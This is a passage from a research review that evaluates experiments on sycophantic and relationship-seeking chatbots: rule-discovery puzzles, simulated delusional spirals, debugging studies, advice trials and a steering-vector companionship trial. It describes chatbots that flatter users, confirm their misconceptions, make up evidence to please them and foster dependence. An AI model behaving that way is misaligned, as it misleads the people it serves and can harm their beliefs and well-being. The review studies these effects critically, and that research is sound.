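The results are clearer for confidence than for discovery. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. Discovery did not differ significantly between these two versions in the preregistered comparison. It was significantly lower with the default version than with the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The largest and most reliable gap in discovery, 23.6 points between the random and default versions (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0),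 comes from an exploratory comparison.

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one. For discovery, however, they counted any difference of up to 11.9 points as equivalence. That margin is wider than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming versions, which they treat as a real difference.

Random sequences may have worked better than disconfirming ones because ruling out one guess often leaves a similar one possible. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "up by 2" but still fits "up by equal steps". The puzzle also differs from the theory's derivation, in which the chatbot invents evidence without regard to the truth. The confirming version could only show sequences that obeyed the true rule, so its users saw nothing false but missed the examples that would have surprised them.

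Dropout varied by group, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The groups differed less in how many people gave a final guess at the rule, and that difference was just short of significant (p = 0.06). If 16% of the random group gave no final guess and all of them had failed to find the rule, the discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the default group's rate. Uneven dropout therefore cannot explain the main result, but it makes the exact confidence figures less reliable.

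Batista and Griffiths report no ratings of the chatbot, so their experiment cannot show that satisfaction and welfare diverged. The only hint of what users thought of it is that more people quit the version that helped most than the one that agreed with them. That would fit with disliking the more helpful version, but they may simply have tired of getting the puzzle wrong.

### Simulated delusional spirals

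In the puzzle, users became surer of a harmless mistake, but in some long conversations with chatbots, people have become convinced of outlandish ideas, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this *delusional spiraling* and use a computer simulation to test whether sycophancy could cause it in someone who reasons perfectly (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026).

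The simulated user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each piece has a 60% chance of being reassuring if vaccines are safe and a 40% chance if they are dangerous. An impartial reply passes on one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most supports her stated opinion, even if it is made up. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

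With an impartial chatbot, users almost never ended up deluded. This happened significantly more often when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half of the users ended up deluded. As in the restaurant example, a chatbot that only agrees leaves users certain of whatever they happened to say early on, and these users were equally likely to start with the true or the false claim. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than one that made them up to please users, so falsehood alone does not explain the effect.

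The researchers then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that never says anything false but still picks the headline the user would like better. Spirals became rarer but did not disappear. When vaccines are safe, a user who says they are dangerous still gets a true but alarming headline 64% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of two headlines is alarming (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). She thinks the chatbot picks headlines at random, so she expects alarming ones 60% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40% if they are safe. The 64% she sees fits the false belief better. If she instead says vaccines are safe, she gets a reassuring headline 84% of the time, which pulls her more strongly toward the truth and helps explain why spirals are rarer with this chatbot.

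The other remedy was to warn users. Informed users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how often this one was sycophantic, so they had to estimate that from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that users learned to discount it. Surprisingly, informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told the truth than to one that lied, probably because flattery is harder to detect in selected facts than in made-up ones.

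These findings rest on different assumptions and deserve different weight. The uninformed user's high rates come from her false belief that the chatbot is impartial, so she is ideal only in how she updates. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. If its rate of sycophancy is drawn evenly from the range she considers possible, Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim to 1 in 99. The simulation therefore shows that a warning cannot remove the danger completely, but the remaining danger is small for a perfectly informed and perfectly rational user. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate affects many people when a product has a billion users.

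They also describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans can resist. That holds only if humans face the same situation as the simulated user, who hears only from the chatbot and keeps going for 100 rounds. A real person can ask a doctor or stop. But real people who detect flattery don't always discount it. Reporters used chat transcripts to reconstruct the spirals of two men who had come to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued anyway.

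### Debugging with a chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured each participant's beliefs, performance and opinion of the chatbot. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs each, one that predicts income and one that predicts wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other, in a balanced random order. This *within-subjects* design compares people with themselves, so it needs fewer participants.

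Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another language model with access to the solutions identified what the student misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the misunderstanding, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct it. The comparison chatbot therefore had better information about students' mistakes than an ordinary chatbot, which would not have access to the solutions. The students also had to write down their own theories about the errors before they started, because in pilot tests people who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both chatbots. The experiment shows how sycophancy affects people who bring their own ideas to the conversation, and the effect is probably smaller for those who don't.

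Students fixed much less with the sycophantic chatbot. The researchers tested each repaired program on new data, using a scale where the original program scored 0% and one with all four errors fixed scored 100%. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. They asked both chatbots a similar number of misguided questions and relied on their advice about equally often, but they spent more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic one. One student, who had spent several rounds trying to get irrelevant code to run, explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

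The researchers had students rate 12 statements about each program before and after, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), then flipped the signs so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved beliefs that had been wrong at the start, and the sycophantic one did not. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots; the difference was in how confidently students held them. Bo and colleagues write that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but wrong beliefs did not get significantly worse, so the result is closer to a failure to correct them.

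The harm may also have been concentrated among people with less experience of AI. The estimated harm was about 22 points for students who used chatbots less often, and the statistical model's coefficients seem to imply only about 4 points for frequent users. With 24 students, this difference is very uncertain.

Students rated the two chatbots about the same for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They did not prefer the chatbot that left them worse off, so this is not a case of divergence. Still, a company relying on these ratings would not have learned that one version was nearly useless for the task. The sample was too small, however, to rule out moderate differences in the ratings in either direction, and students did feel that the less sycophantic chatbot had improved their program more, offered more alternative ideas and kept them more engaged.

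When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, only 7 of the 24 students described anything related to sycophancy. Another 12 had noticed no differences, and 5 mentioned things like formatting or tone. Several others blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because the student's questions were uninformed. Another student dismissed a correct warning from the less sycophantic chatbot and then rated that chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

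People recognize sycophancy much more easily when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants talked with chatbots about personal or moral issues and rated the highly sycophantic ones as far more sycophantic (d = 2.32). These participants knew from the questions what to look for, and they were not busy fixing a program. The difference suggests that a company could learn about sycophancy by asking users directly, even if general helpfulness ratings miss it.

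### Policy discussions and emails

Naveed and Fain found the clearest difference in satisfaction. Each of their 200 participants used one of the four versions of the chatbot to discuss three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, scored lower than the default after adjustment, by 0.64 points for satisfaction, 0.52 for trust and 0.78 for respect, all on five-point scales. The difference was largest for respect, so people may have objected to how the chatbot disagreed as much as to the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain note that they did not vary agreement and tone separately.

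The versions differed less in their effect on participants' opinions. Participants changed their opinion rating in 36.1% of discussions with the objective version and 37.7% with the default, and the overall difference among the four versions was not significant. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default. Across all versions, though, confidence rose on average, and the average change did not differ significantly between them. None of these figures measures accuracy, because the proposals are matters of opinion and a participant who became less confident may have been right to begin with.

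In the automated tests, the objective version was more accurate than the default only when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. On ordinary test questions without such pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. The objective version therefore had no more knowledge than the others but was better at keeping to a correct answer, which would help users mainly when they argue against one.

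The email task comes closest to testing whether users benefit from accuracy under pressure. A separate group of 198 people drafted two complaints, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, got feedback from one of the versions, and revised their drafts. A language model graded the revised emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version each person had used. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails scored only 0.03 points higher after adjustment (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). That rules out a large benefit, at least for emails that many participants could probably write well enough on their own.

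None of these studies found, in a single comparison, that users preferred one chatbot and had less accurate beliefs after using it. The table lists what each study compared and measured.

| Study and comparison | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on accuracy | Both from the same comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues: sycophantic against disagreeable | Users preferred and chose the sycophantic chatbot | Not measured for political beliefs; extremity and certainty were higher | No |
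| Batista and Griffiths: default against random examples | Not reported | 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5% | No |
| Chandra and colleagues: sycophantic against impartial | None, because the users were simulated | More simulated users became sure of a falsehood | No |
| Bo and colleagues: high against low sycophancy | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment | Wrong beliefs improved only with low sycophancy; 4.8% of the possible repair, against 49.3% | Yes |
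| Naveed and Fain: default against objective | 4.41 out of 5, against 3.76 | 59.6% against 81.9% in automated tests; not measured in users | No |

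## Trials of personal advice over several weeks

A comforting conversation may lift someone's mood for an evening but make no difference a week later, or its effects may build up if the person returns every other day. A single-session experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers who follow up after a few weeks can. They can also ask whether participants took the advice and how they are getting on with their friends. Small effects are harder to detect over several weeks, though, because other events in participants' lives also affect the results.

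Three randomized trials followed people who discussed personal matters with chatbots for five days to three weeks. One of them found that satisfaction and welfare diverged.

### What flattery supplies

That trial is the fourth of five preregistered studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, who recruited 3,075 people in total and used GPT-4o throughout. The first three gave the researchers reason to expect that a chatbot would affect people's relationships.

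In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They cared much more about emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) from someone close than from an AI, but cared equally about practical advice from both. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one got higher ratings for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), the two kinds of support that people in the first study wanted more from those close to them, but not for practical advice (d = 0.07).

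In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place or how they went.

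### Three weeks with a sycophantic adviser

The main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, on topics they picked from a list that included relationships, careers and personal habits. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys.

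Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood by it and found it more helpful than users of the other two. They also felt better after the conversations and intended more strongly to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, but faster with the sycophantic one. No other measure taken after each session increased.

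The effects outside the chat were smaller and mostly absent. In the table, a positive number means the sycophantic group scored higher than the neutral group.

| Outcome | Difference (Cohen's d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
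| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No |

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and a difference of 0.19 points would be hard to notice in any one person. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. Only one of the four main outcomes changed, the preference for advice from the AI, so the finding about social satisfaction needs a replication that makes it the main outcome.

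This is still a case of divergence, because the sycophantic group also thought better of its chatbot. It is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, because the sycophantic chatbot was compared with a neutral one instead of a disapproving one. But the better mood after each conversation is a benefit, at least on a hedonist view, and general emotional well-being did not differ between the three chatbots.

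The effects showed little sign of accumulating. The shift toward asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted, but grew little in the later weeks. Three weeks of flattery also did not significantly inflate people's opinions of themselves, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after one short political conversation. The two experiments used different topics and comparison arms, and people may not draw conclusions about their own intelligence from advice about their habits.

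### Why other people might seem less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned users against the people they complained about, but the same team's experiment with 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation.

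The researchers tested this idea with *mediation analysis*, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. The narrower gap accounted for 0.079 points (41%) of the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction, and the rest was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). How understood people felt by the AI did not explain the difference on its own, so the researchers conclude that the chatbot reduced satisfaction by making users feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did.

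That conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports. The unexplained part, about 0.11 points, was not significant, but it is larger than the explained part. The researchers randomized only the chatbot, not the gap, so something else could have affected both the gap and people's satisfaction.

Another problem is that the gap is calculated by subtracting how understood someone feels by the AI from how understood she feels by other people. Someone whose friends understand her will usually have a wider gap and enjoy her friends' company more, whichever chatbot she uses. The gap would therefore predict satisfaction with other people even if feeling understood by the AI had no influence on it. Since the sycophantic chatbot narrows the gap by making people feel more understood by the AI, the analysis would still attribute part of the chatbot's effect to the gap. Feeling understood by the AI did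 not explain the difference by itself, which fits this reading at least as well as the researchers' own.

Another possible explanation is the advice people received. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. Its users also intended more strongly to follow it. If some did, their friends and partners may have become a little less pleasant to deal with. The researchers call the change "perceptual rather than behavioral" because people spent as much time with others as before, but their conversations could have gotten worse.

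### Compared with no chatbot

The trial's group without a chatbot cannot be used to tell whether the sycophantic chatbot made anyone's social life less satisfying, because the researchers seem to have measured social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, which this group did not take. The reported difference is between users of the sycophantic chatbot and users of a neutral one. If the neutral chatbot helped its users get along with people by presenting several perspectives on each problem, the sycophantic one may have done no harm.

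Ibrahim and colleagues found a small positive effect on general well-being, which they call suggestive, from using a chatbot compared with not using one. This effect may not come from the AI, because the chatbot users spent 12 sessions thinking about their problems while the other group had nothing to do between the surveys. Writing about the same topics in a notebook might have helped just as much, and a control group that did so would test this.

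In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI (p = 0.02). Those on the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socializing during it. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

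These results don't contradict the three-week trial, because the treatments were different. Zhao and colleagues removed all AI assistants from people who mostly used them for work and other practical tasks; 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. The three-week trial added a chatbot for personal advice and, as far as its design shows, left the rest of people's AI use alone. Participants in the deactivation trial also knew they were taking a break, and some may have made an extra effort to see friends. The deactivation trial shows that AI can affect people's social lives without flattery or intimate conversations, but it didn't test whether people are more satisfied with the kind of AI that makes them lonelier.

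### Choosing the flattering chatbot

People who had used only one of the chatbots for three weeks could not say which of the three they would have picked. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 other people tried all three in random order, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to keep talking to, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Judging by the reported test statistic, the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

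Participants' reasons for their choices match those in the earlier studies. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who picked either of the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

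This study did not measure welfare, so it cannot show on its own that satisfaction and welfare diverge. It does show that if a company let users choose, most would pick the version whose users were less satisfied with their social lives in the longer trial. But each conversation lasted only three turns, which is enough to notice warmth but probably not enough to judge the advice, let alone what three weeks of it might do. Even after so brief a trial, 45.4% of participants preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them.

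### Following the advice

The three-week trial recorded whether people intended to act on the chatbot's advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked participants in its own study whether they had followed the advice they received. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then questioned them again two to three weeks later. About 95% took part in the follow-up.

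Participants chose a problem to do with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions discussed the problem. They differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, whether they were told to suggest concrete steps, and whether they had information about the user. The ninth, the control, talked about the person's hobbies or interests instead. Earlier studies had found that a friendly chat with an AI on any topic can lift people's mood for a while, which would have looked like a benefit of the advice in a comparison with no conversation.

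At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby figure is high because that chatbot also made suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. People did not seem more careful when the stakes were higher. More than 60% reported following the advice even when the researchers' automated grader rated the stakes high or very high. These figures are self-reported, however, and someone who already planned to phone her sister may count the call as following the chatbot's advice.

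Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, including scales for depression, anxiety, sleep and mood, into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). After two to three weeks, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The interval excludes all but a very small lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. About 6% to 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range or got noticeably worse on the short scales for depression and anxiety, and the rates were similar across chatbots.

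The researchers think the hobby chat gave people a temporary boost, so the early dip does not necessarily mean that talking about problems harmed anyone. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it could not compare either kind of chat with doing nothing. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies before users saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one, so an ordinary chatbot might do slightly worse.

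People who followed the chatbot's advice had better well-being at the follow-up than people who did not, by 0.11. This does not show that the advice worked, because there was also a difference, of 0.17, among people who had talked about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow more advice and feel better for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Neither satisfaction nor lasting well-being clearly differed between the two groups, so the trial does not show even a partial divergence between satisfaction and welfare. Following advice is a poor measure of satisfaction, because it is at most an indirect sign of trust in the chatbot and the groups had different kinds of advice to follow. When Luettgau and colleagues asked directly whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, the groups gave about the same answer. The trial does show that chatbots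 can influence what people do without bringing a measurable lasting benefit.

Giving the chatbot personal information slightly increased both its influence and users' welfare. When it had the user's background, survey answers and details of the problem, the share of people who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08). The researchers suggest that tailored advice is more useful and easier to carry out. But people with the personalized version ended up no better off than people who had talked about their hobbies.

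In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot had flattered them more, although overall sycophancy made no clear difference. The researchers did not vary flattery, so flattery may not be the reason they followed it. People who were already eager to act may have drawn more praise from the chatbot.

### Five days with a personalized chatbot

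Commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users, which might make the chatbots better liked, more useful or harder to resist. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot started afresh every day, a second group's received a summary of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who began, 992 finished and passed the attention checks.

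Users rated the personalized chatbots much higher than the unpersonalized one for seeming to know them, by 0.80 points for the chatbot with a memory and 0.94 for the one with a profile, but they did not like the personalized chatbots better. As the days passed, users in all three groups found their chatbot more competent and useful and felt closer to it, at about the same rate. Closeness averaged 4.16 on a seven-step scale without personalization, 4.18 with a memory and 4.22 with a profile. Personalization also did not affect users' regret about what they had shared or their confidence in handling difficulties alone.

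After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less willing to act on its advice, by 0.34 points if it had a memory and 0.39 if it had a profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users found it intrusive that a chatbot knew things about them so early. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that both personalized chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may have made the advice less appealing.

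The outcome closest to welfare is how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. The researchers report that comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell over the five days in the group whose chatbot had no personalization and in the group whose chatbot had a memory. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any of these people. The group whose chatbot had a profile did not show the same drop. Its comfort with asking an expert was about 0.3 points higher than in the group without personalization, and the difference for friends was smaller and not significant.

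Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, which would make people less inclined to use it in place of a person. Users' ratings give this little support, since they felt just as close to it as to the other chatbots and found it just as friendly and pleasant. Because the study measured many outcomes and the effect on this one was modest, the difference may not appear again in another trial.

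Personalization did not raise satisfaction, so the randomized comparisons show neither divergence nor partial divergence. The changes over the five days look more like divergence, because people's opinion of the chatbot rose while two groups became less comfortable asking other people for help. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so no randomized comparison shows that the chatbot caused these changes. People who spend a week examining what is wrong with their relationships might become more hesitant to ask a friend for advice even without a chatbot. A group that worked through the same five topics without one would test this.

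## Trials of companionship over several weeks

Someone who talks to a chatbot for company can judge it mainly by whether the conversations are enjoyable and whether they want another. That is less to go on than someone has after asking how to handle a quarrel, since they can judge the chatbot partly by how the quarrel turns out. Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a heavy smoker may crave the next cigarette and hardly enjoy it.

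Liking and wanting are both measures of satisfaction, because both concern the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether the two diverge when a chatbot acts like a friend. They measured liking with ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly with *separation distress*, which is how far people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also asked how likely people were to seek companionship from an AI in future.

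### Setting the dose

The researchers needed chatbots that differed, as far as possible, only in how much they sought a relationship. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through layers before it picks the next word. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to change how the model behaves.

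Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a user's message with two possible replies. In one reply, the model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. The other reply was formal and impersonal. An algorithm adjusted the vector until adding it to the model's activations at the chosen layer made the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The steered model continues from *a* + λ*v*, where *a* stands for the activations, *v* for the vector and λ for the dose. The model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual at a dose of 0, and is friendliest at +1 and coldest at −1.

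Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a calibration study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and about equally coherent.

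However, the vector also increased sycophancy, which rose on automated tests from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its friendlier chatbots were probably also more flattering, so it cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

To see where real products fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. This trend comes from comparing whatever models companies released, so it shows how the market changed but not why.

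### A month of weekday conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomized the dose (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), the subject (the person's own emotional life or UK policy debates) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. A separate study randomized 1,506 other people in the same way but gave them only one session, with a follow-up about a month later.

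The table gives the main trial's results, averaged over the month for measures that people answered repeatedly. "Relationship-seeking" combines the two positive doses and "relationship-avoiding" the two negative ones, so the comparison is with chatbots made deliberately colder than usual. Emotional health is in standard deviations, and all other rows are in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political conversations |
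|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

People rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues attribute the change about equally to people tiring of the friendly chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session (about 3 points over the month), and warming to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. They conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later.

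Wanting did not fade in the same way. Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with the friendly chatbots, and it rose over the month in every group, slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect sadness about the study ending. The wish for AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, because the researchers also measured it before the trial and adjusted for the earlier answers. In the single-session study, the dose had no significant effect on this wish a month later, which suggests that the effect requires repeated contact.

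None of this improved people's health, so satisfaction and welfare partly diverged. Social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the friendly chatbots (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), and emotional health was the same. Friendly chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after conversations, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

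The chatbot's memory made no difference to ratings or health, although people clearly noticed it. This matches the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which users did not like the personalized chatbots any better.

### Emotional conversations

Satisfaction and welfare diverged more fully between conversation topics. People who discussed their emotional lives liked the chatbot more than those who debated policy, and wanted AI companionship more, but ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01). The difference is less than a third of what researchers usually call small. The ratings also partly reflected the worse outcome, since people found the emotional conversations less helpful.

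Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have led people to miss a benefit without harming them. People who debated policy for a month scored 0.09 standard deviations better on emotional health than people who had a single session, while those who discussed their feelings for a month scored about the same. This comparison is not randomized, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, but that would not easily explain why only the policy group did better.

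### The most attractive dose

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the wish for AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of +0.5, and the friendliest chatbot was less popular. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. A company that made its chatbot gradually warmer and stopped when ratings began to fall would therefore end up near the dose that creates the most attachment. The median 2025 model was already more than halfway to that dose.

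The researchers also tested attachment by seeing whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, they told participants that the servwould be shut down and let them either say goodbye or leave at once, for the same pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9).

This test only partly supports the ratings. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly chatbots but were also common with the coldest one, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between friendly and cold chatbots. Some people may have said goodbye to the coldest chatbot out of politeness or curiosity about how it would respond. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

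Kirk and colleagues also report that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but this figure is an odds ratio. Since 44% said goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28% did so after one session. People were therefore closer to one and a half times as likely to say goodbye after a month. This comparison is again between the two separately recruited samples.

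### One person in 23

Averages can hide people who become dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking (engaging and likeable ratings combined) and separation distress rose or fell over the month. Liking fell while distress rose for 23.0% of participants, a pattern they called "decoupled dependency". Both measures rose for 45.2%, both fell for 18.1%, and liking rose while distress fell for 13.8%.

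The effect of friendliness was expressed as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine of how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be harmed. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for friendly chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% with friendly chatbots and 21% with cold ones). It was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a friendly chatbot compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

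The first of these figures is statistically fragile. The researchers got p = 0.025 with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger (p = 0.002).

The definition of dependence is a bigger problem than the statistics. It considers the direction of change but not the amount, so someone who enjoyed the chatbot one point less and felt one point sadder about finishing would count as dependent. It doesn't require trouble stopping or neglect of sleep, work or friends. The share of people counted as dependent can also rise without anyone wanting the chatbot more. Liking tended to fall with friendly chatbots and rise with cold ones, which alone would put more users of friendly chatbots in the "dependency" group. The figure is better read as the number of people per additional case of falling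 enjoyment and growing sadness about finishing, which might or might not be an early stage of dependence.

### Changed ideas about AI

One of the largest effects was on how people saw the chatbot. On a scale from tool to friend, users of the friendly versions placed theirs 14.5 points closer to friend. After a month, their belief that AI systems are really conscious was also 4.9 points stronger, though most people still did not think so. A single session had no such effect. If AI systems are not conscious, the friendly chatbots made people's beliefs less accurate, which would be another worse welfare outcome. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because there is no accepted test of machine consciousness.

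### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining a topic (personal, non-personal or the user's choice) with a medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). The outcomes included loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

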